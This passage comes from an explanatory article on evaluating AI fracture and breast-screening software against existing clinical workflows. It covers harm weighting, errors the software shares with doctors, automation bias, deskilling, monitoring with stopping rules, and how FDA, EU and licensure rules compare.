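| 10 points | 198 | 66,000 | 16,500 |
| 5 points | 791 | 264,000 | 66,000 |
| 2.5 points | 3,166 | 1,055,000 | 264,000 |

A paired design, such as ScreenTrustCAD's, requires staff to read every scan under both workflows. They know that another team is checking the same scan, which may change how carefully they look. It also can't compare interval cancers between the workflows.

A health service can also begin with a loose margin and tighten it as data accumulate after launch. It could rule out a 10-point loss in a trial of 66,000 women, then introduce the AI in a randomly chosen half of its clinics and require the combined data to rule out a 5-point loss by a fixed date. Testing the data five times at the 5% level would raise the chance of passing a workflow that is 5 points worse to about 13%, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

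In a programme as large as England's, 264,000 women attend in about six weeks. But their interval cancers take up to three years to appear, so most of the wait would be for follow-up rather than recruitment.

### Count harm to patients

The fracture trial counted a broken toe the same as a broken hip. A missed toe fracture usually heals anyway, but a missed crack in the hip can shift, so that the patient needs a hip replacement instead of a small operation. The best evidence on harm is what happens to patients, such as operations, disability and deaths, but these are rare enough that measuring them can take an enormous trial. Bilal Mateen thought a test of AI Consult in Kenya would need 139,000 people. A smaller trial can instead weight each error by its severity, with doctors and patients choosing the weights before they see the results.

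The hospital had divided its cases into three groups before the trial began.

| | Fractures in each arm | Missed by doctor and radiologist | Missed by doctor and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' hips and spines | 400 | 10 (2.5%) | 22 (5.5%) |
| Children | 440 | 18 (4.1%) | 29 (6.6%) |
| Adults' other bones | 1,360 | 60 (4.4%) | 26 (1.9%) |
| All | 2,200 | 88 (4.0%) | 77 (3.5%) |

If one missed hip or spine fracture counts as much as ten others, the total harm is 178 with the radiologist and 275 with the software. The new workflow misses an eighth fewer fractures but does 54% more harm. It does more harm whenever a missed hip or spine fracture is more than about twice as bad as another missed fracture. Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 22 missed hip and spine fractures against 10 about one time in 20, so the hospital can't be certain that the software is worse at finding them.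 But it has no evidence that the software is safe for these fractures, and it has a good reason to keep the radiologist.

### Measure the errors the software shares with the doctors

Judged alone, the software did better than the radiologists on hips and spines, missing 32 of the 400 fractures while they missed 40. But the emergency doctors caught 30 of the radiologists' 40 misses and only 10 of the software's 32, because the doctors, like the software, tended to miss faint cracks.

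A comparison with human performance should require a paired-error audit, in which clinicians and the AI judge the same cases independently. If serious harm affects about 1% of cases, Amoei and colleagues suggest auditing at least 1,000, so that about ten involve serious harm. That is enough to notice a problem but not to measure it precisely.

The hospital could have found its hip problem before the trial by running the software over last year's X-rays. Those include about 1,800 hip and spine fractures, and the doctors' and radiologists' readings are already on file. The records leave out any fracture that both the doctor and the radiologist missed, unless the patient came back, so this test makes the present workflow look more accurate than it is. It also depends on the company's cooperation. Amoei and colleagues advise buyers to require, as a condition of purchase, access to the software's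 logs and the right to test it silently on their own cases.

### Set a margin for each patient group

Doctors with the software missed 29 children's fractures, compared with 18 for doctors with radiologists. The true gap could be as wide as five percentage points, so the software fails the hospital's margin of 1.5 points for this group. The software might still be harmless to children, but finding out would take about 2,100 children's fractures in each arm, and the hospital group would need more than two years to collect them.

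To give a separate answer for one group of women, a breast screening trial needs as many women from that group as it would need in total for a single overall answer. If the group makes up a tenth of all women, the trial has to enrol 1.3 million women in each arm to include 130,000 from that group. The two arms together would include more women than the United Kingdom screens in a year.

The cheapest substitute is to pool stored scans from many hospitals. With the paired design above, about 400 cancers from the group would be enough for a 5-point margin. Statisticians can also borrow information from the larger group by assuming that a small group resembles it until the data show otherwise, but the hospital is trying to check that assumption.

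A hospital should also decide in advance what happens to groups that are too small to test. If the AI passes for a group whenever no significant difference appears, it passes most easily for the smallest groups. The safer default is to keep these patients on the existing workflow, as long as that workflow is reasonably good. The fracture hospital does this for children and for adults with rare bone diseases.

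### Test doctors on cases the software gets wrong

The hospital needs to know whether doctors abandon a correct reading when the software disagrees. It can test this in a reader study that mixes the software's real misses with ordinary X-rays in realistic proportions. Planted errors would be easier to arrange, but they can exaggerate the harm. At a miss rate of 6%, collecting 100 real misses requires about 1,700 fractures, which would take two months of stored X-rays.

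Twenty doctors read the set twice, weeks apart. They find 50% of the 100 fractures without the software, but stand by a correct reading in only 42% when the software shows no fracture. This drop matters because a doctor who withdraws her finding no longer disagrees with the software, so no radiologist sees the X-ray.

A simple fix is for the hospital to make the doctor's first reading binding, so that any fracture she saw before looking at the software's answer always goes to a radiologist. If doctors had then caught half of the software's misses, the total number of fractures missed in the trial would have been about 66 instead of 77.

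A hospital can run a cheaper version of this test using logs. If the system records each doctor's reading before and after they see the software's answer, the hospital can count how often doctors changed a right reading to a wrong one. But it can count these changes only for patients whose fracture somebody eventually found.

### Measure unaided skill before and after

To detect deskilling, the hospital has to test both the emergency doctors and the radiologists before it switches the software on. Detecting a fall from 88% to 83% in the share of fractures that doctors find takes at least 610 readings of fractures before the change and as many after. If forty doctors each read 30 fractures, mixed with normal X-rays, each round of testing gives 1,200 readings of fractures. The extra readings help because readings by the same doctor tend to resemble one another.

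This is much easier than in colonoscopy, where a hospital can't ask its doctors to examine the same patients again. The hospital should also test doctors at a site that hasn't yet received the software, since a change in staff or training could affect both sites.

In the example, doctors find 88% of fractures before the trial and 87% six months later. The uncertainty range for this change runs from a fall of almost 4 points to a small rise, so a 5-point loss is unlikely so far. Six months is too short to show much about trainees. The binding first readings provide a continuous check at no extra cost, although doctors may look less carefully when they know that software will follow.

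### Monitor, re-test and fix a stopping rule in advance

The software is still suitable for X-rays of adults' bones other than hips and spines, about 31,000 patients a year. Doctors and the software would both clear about 23,000 of these X-rays, but roughly one in 200 of those cleared would show a fracture.

Each month, a radiologist reads 500 randomly chosen cleared X-rays. In a normal month she would find two or three missed fractures. If a software update or a new X-ray machine made such misses four times as common, she would find about ten. Before launch, the hospital decides to stop the software if she finds eight or more in a month. This rule would cause a false alarm about once in 20 years. It would detect a fault of this size within a month about 80% of the time, and within two months 95% of the time.

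Stopping can be partial. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes that hospitals withhold, downgrade or suspend an AI's actions when the conditions that justified them no longer hold. Here, a downgrade would mean that radiologists go back to reading every X-ray while doctors still see the software's marks. Amoei and colleagues add that named people should have the power to pause the tool. Otherwise, a committee might spend weeks debating whether eight was due to chance.

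Re-testing after an update can take very little work. If a hospital has kept a set of X-rays and its doctors' first readings of them, it can run the new version on the set overnight. It can then recalculate which fractures both the software and the doctors would miss, without asking anyone to read the X-rays again. The hospital has to replace the X-rays from time to time and keep them from the company, which could otherwise tune the software to them.

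### The decision on the fracture software

The table compares the three choices, using the missed fractures from the trial. The last column includes the 6,000 random checks a year and assumes that doctors and the software disagree on 8% of X-rays.

| | Missed hips and spines | Other missed fractures | Weighted harm | X-rays that radiologists read in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the radiologist's check | 10 | 78 | 178 | 50,000 |
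| Use the software for everybody | 22 | 55 | 275 | 10,000 |
| Use it for adults' other bones only | 10 | 44 | 144 | 27,600 |

The hospital chooses the limited deployment, which saves about 17,600 fewer readings than it could have but does the least harm. The hospital would have missed about 55 more hip and spine fractures a year if it had bought the software for everybody based on the reader study. If it had refused the software, it would have kept missing about 155 other fractures a year that the limited deployment catches.

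The permission requires that doctors' first readings be binding, that the monthly checks continue, and that the hospital review the decision after a year. It can extend to children if pooled data from several hospitals meet the margin set for them. Some of the software's large advantage on adults' other bones may be luck, so the advantage may shrink, and the monthly checks would show any decline.

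### What regulators require in December 2026

No regulator asks for all of this. Most AI devices reach the US market after their makers show the FDA that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, so the comparison is usually with older software rather than with doctors' current workflow. The agency published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their life. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes developers' duties under it as testing in representative populations, addressing bias early and monitoring for drift. The guidance is still a draft, but finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

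The FDA already has final guidance on updates, issued in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a company can submit a plan of future changes with its application and then make those changes without a new application for each. This makes it easier to fix a flaw quickly, but it also leaves re-testing to the company, which doesn't know which cases a particular hospital's doctors tend to miss.

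A 2016 US law exempts certain decision-support software from these rules if it doesn't analyse images and the professionals it advises can review the basis for its advice themselves. The exemption relies on professionals to catch bad advice, but the planted-error experiments show that they often don't, even after training.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI comes closer to the seven requirements, but the FDA stresses that it sets no expectations for evidence. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it most fully. Developers would first test the finished product on ten elements, including its performance in different patient groups, its handling of uncertainty, and whether it sends too many or too few people to emergency care. They would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, though this "might not require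 a prospective clinical study in every case". Where there is no single correct answer, developers could compare the product with an expert panel or a median clinician, though neither is necessarily the person the software would replace.

The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, has campaigned for this approach since 2024 and correctly argues that a study before launch covers only one version at one moment. But the approach is safe only if monitoring can detect the likely failures and somebody has agreed in advance to act on them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. Lenz notes that the FDA's device centre has been reluctant in practice to take this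 approach, although earlier guidance allows it. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. By the time of MedTech Dive's report, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI.

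The European Union's AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a political agreement in May 2026 settled that classification. Gitau lists ongoing human oversight, documented data quality and monitoring after launch among the Act's duties. The Act's article on oversight requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias and to override or stop the system. Being aware of the bias doesn't remove it, and the Act doesn't require anyone to measure how well the overseers catch errors.

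Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 also delayed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A separate proposal from the European Commission's health department would take AI medical devices out of the high-risk rules altogether. It was still under negotiation before the amendments passed, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*.

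In Great Britain, rules that took effect in June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices more closely after sale. NICE's temporary permission for DERM requires evidence on dark skin, a rare official example of a rule that a tool's use in a particular patient group must be justified after launch.

### Licensing autonomous AI

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* in April 2026 that the United States license autonomous clinical AI much as it licenses doctors. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026) summarises this as software that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, using the example of a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human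 candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exams. It would next work under supervision, like a trainee doctor, while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases. It would then receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. The licence would have to be renewed every year or two. A new federal office would run the system, and its certification would bind the states.

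The exam is the weakest step, because Wu and colleagues found that models' scores on medical exam questions did not significantly predict how safe their advice was. The supervised period could be much stronger if it includes enough cases. To show that fewer than 1% of visits involve a severe error, reviewers need about 300 visits in a row without one. Even an AI that made a severe error in one visit in 200 would have only a 22% chance of passing that test, so a practical rule would allow a few severe errors over a larger number of visits.

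Bergman also calls local testing "nonnegotiable" and cites Epic's sepsis model as the reason. But the proposal, as he describes it, includes no comparison of the clinic's patients with similar patients elsewhere and no separate margins for different patient groups.

| Requirement | FDA rules and draft guidance for AI devices | FDA's generative AI paper | EU AI Act | Licensure proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
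| Compare with the old workflow | Usually with an older device | Not always | No | No |
| Count harm | Seldom | Partly, through tests of safety behaviour | Risk assessment only | Partly, through case review |
| Measure shared errors | No | No | No | No |
| Set a margin for each group | Testing but no margin | Testing but no margin | Rules on data quality | No |
| Test the team when the AI is wrong | Not specifically | Partly, automation bias is one test topic | Awareness only | No clinician on each case |
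| Measure unaided skill | No | No | No | No |
| Monitor, re-test and stop | Monitoring and planned updates | Monitoring and re-testing | Monitoring and power to stop | Monitoring and renewal |

None of the four requires a measure of shared errors or of unaided skill, and none sets a numerical stopping rule. A hospital can meet these three requirements by itself more cheaply than the others.

A rival model bill would require much less. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, published the latest version in September 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that an AI provider would get a two-year provisional licence, then a full one once it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide on the provisional licence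 within 90 days, the company would receive it automatically on its own sworn statement. A reasonably prudent provider is roughly one who isn't negligent, so the AI could replace doctors who are much better than that. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. The American Medical Association rejects the premise of both proposals in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

### When fewer requirements are enough

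Running all seven checks on every program would delay useful tools and overburden small hospitals. Liu and Liu's scale of autonomy can help decide how much evidence to require. It runs from software that only supplies information, through software that gives advice or acts with a clinician's confirmation, to software that manages care by itself. Liu and Liu rate each task separately, so one product can need little evidence for one task and a great deal for another.

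Where no clinician reads the scans, as in some tuberculosis screening, there is no need to test whether the software's errors overlap with doctors' errors or whether doctors lose their reading skill. The clinic still needs to count false alarms, check how well the software works for the groups it serves, and monitor the results. If the software only changes the order in which radiologists read scans, the hospital should mainly measure whether patients at the bottom of the list wait dangerously long. If it also displays its ratings, the hospital should test whether radiologists look less carefully at scans rated low-risk.

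Good evidence from elsewhere can replace part of a local evaluation. A Swedish region that adopts the workflow tested in the MASAI trial, with the same version of the software, does not need to repeat the trial. It should still run the software silently on its own scans for a few weeks, to see whether its machines and patients produce scores similar to those in the trial, and set its own stopping rule.

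A short pilot that keeps the old workflow as a backup also needs less evidence beforehand. Software that permanently replaces a human check needs the full list. If the fracture company later proposed letting its software send patients home without any doctor looking at the X-ray, the trial above would not cover that use, because emergency doctors caught nearly half of the fractures the software missed.
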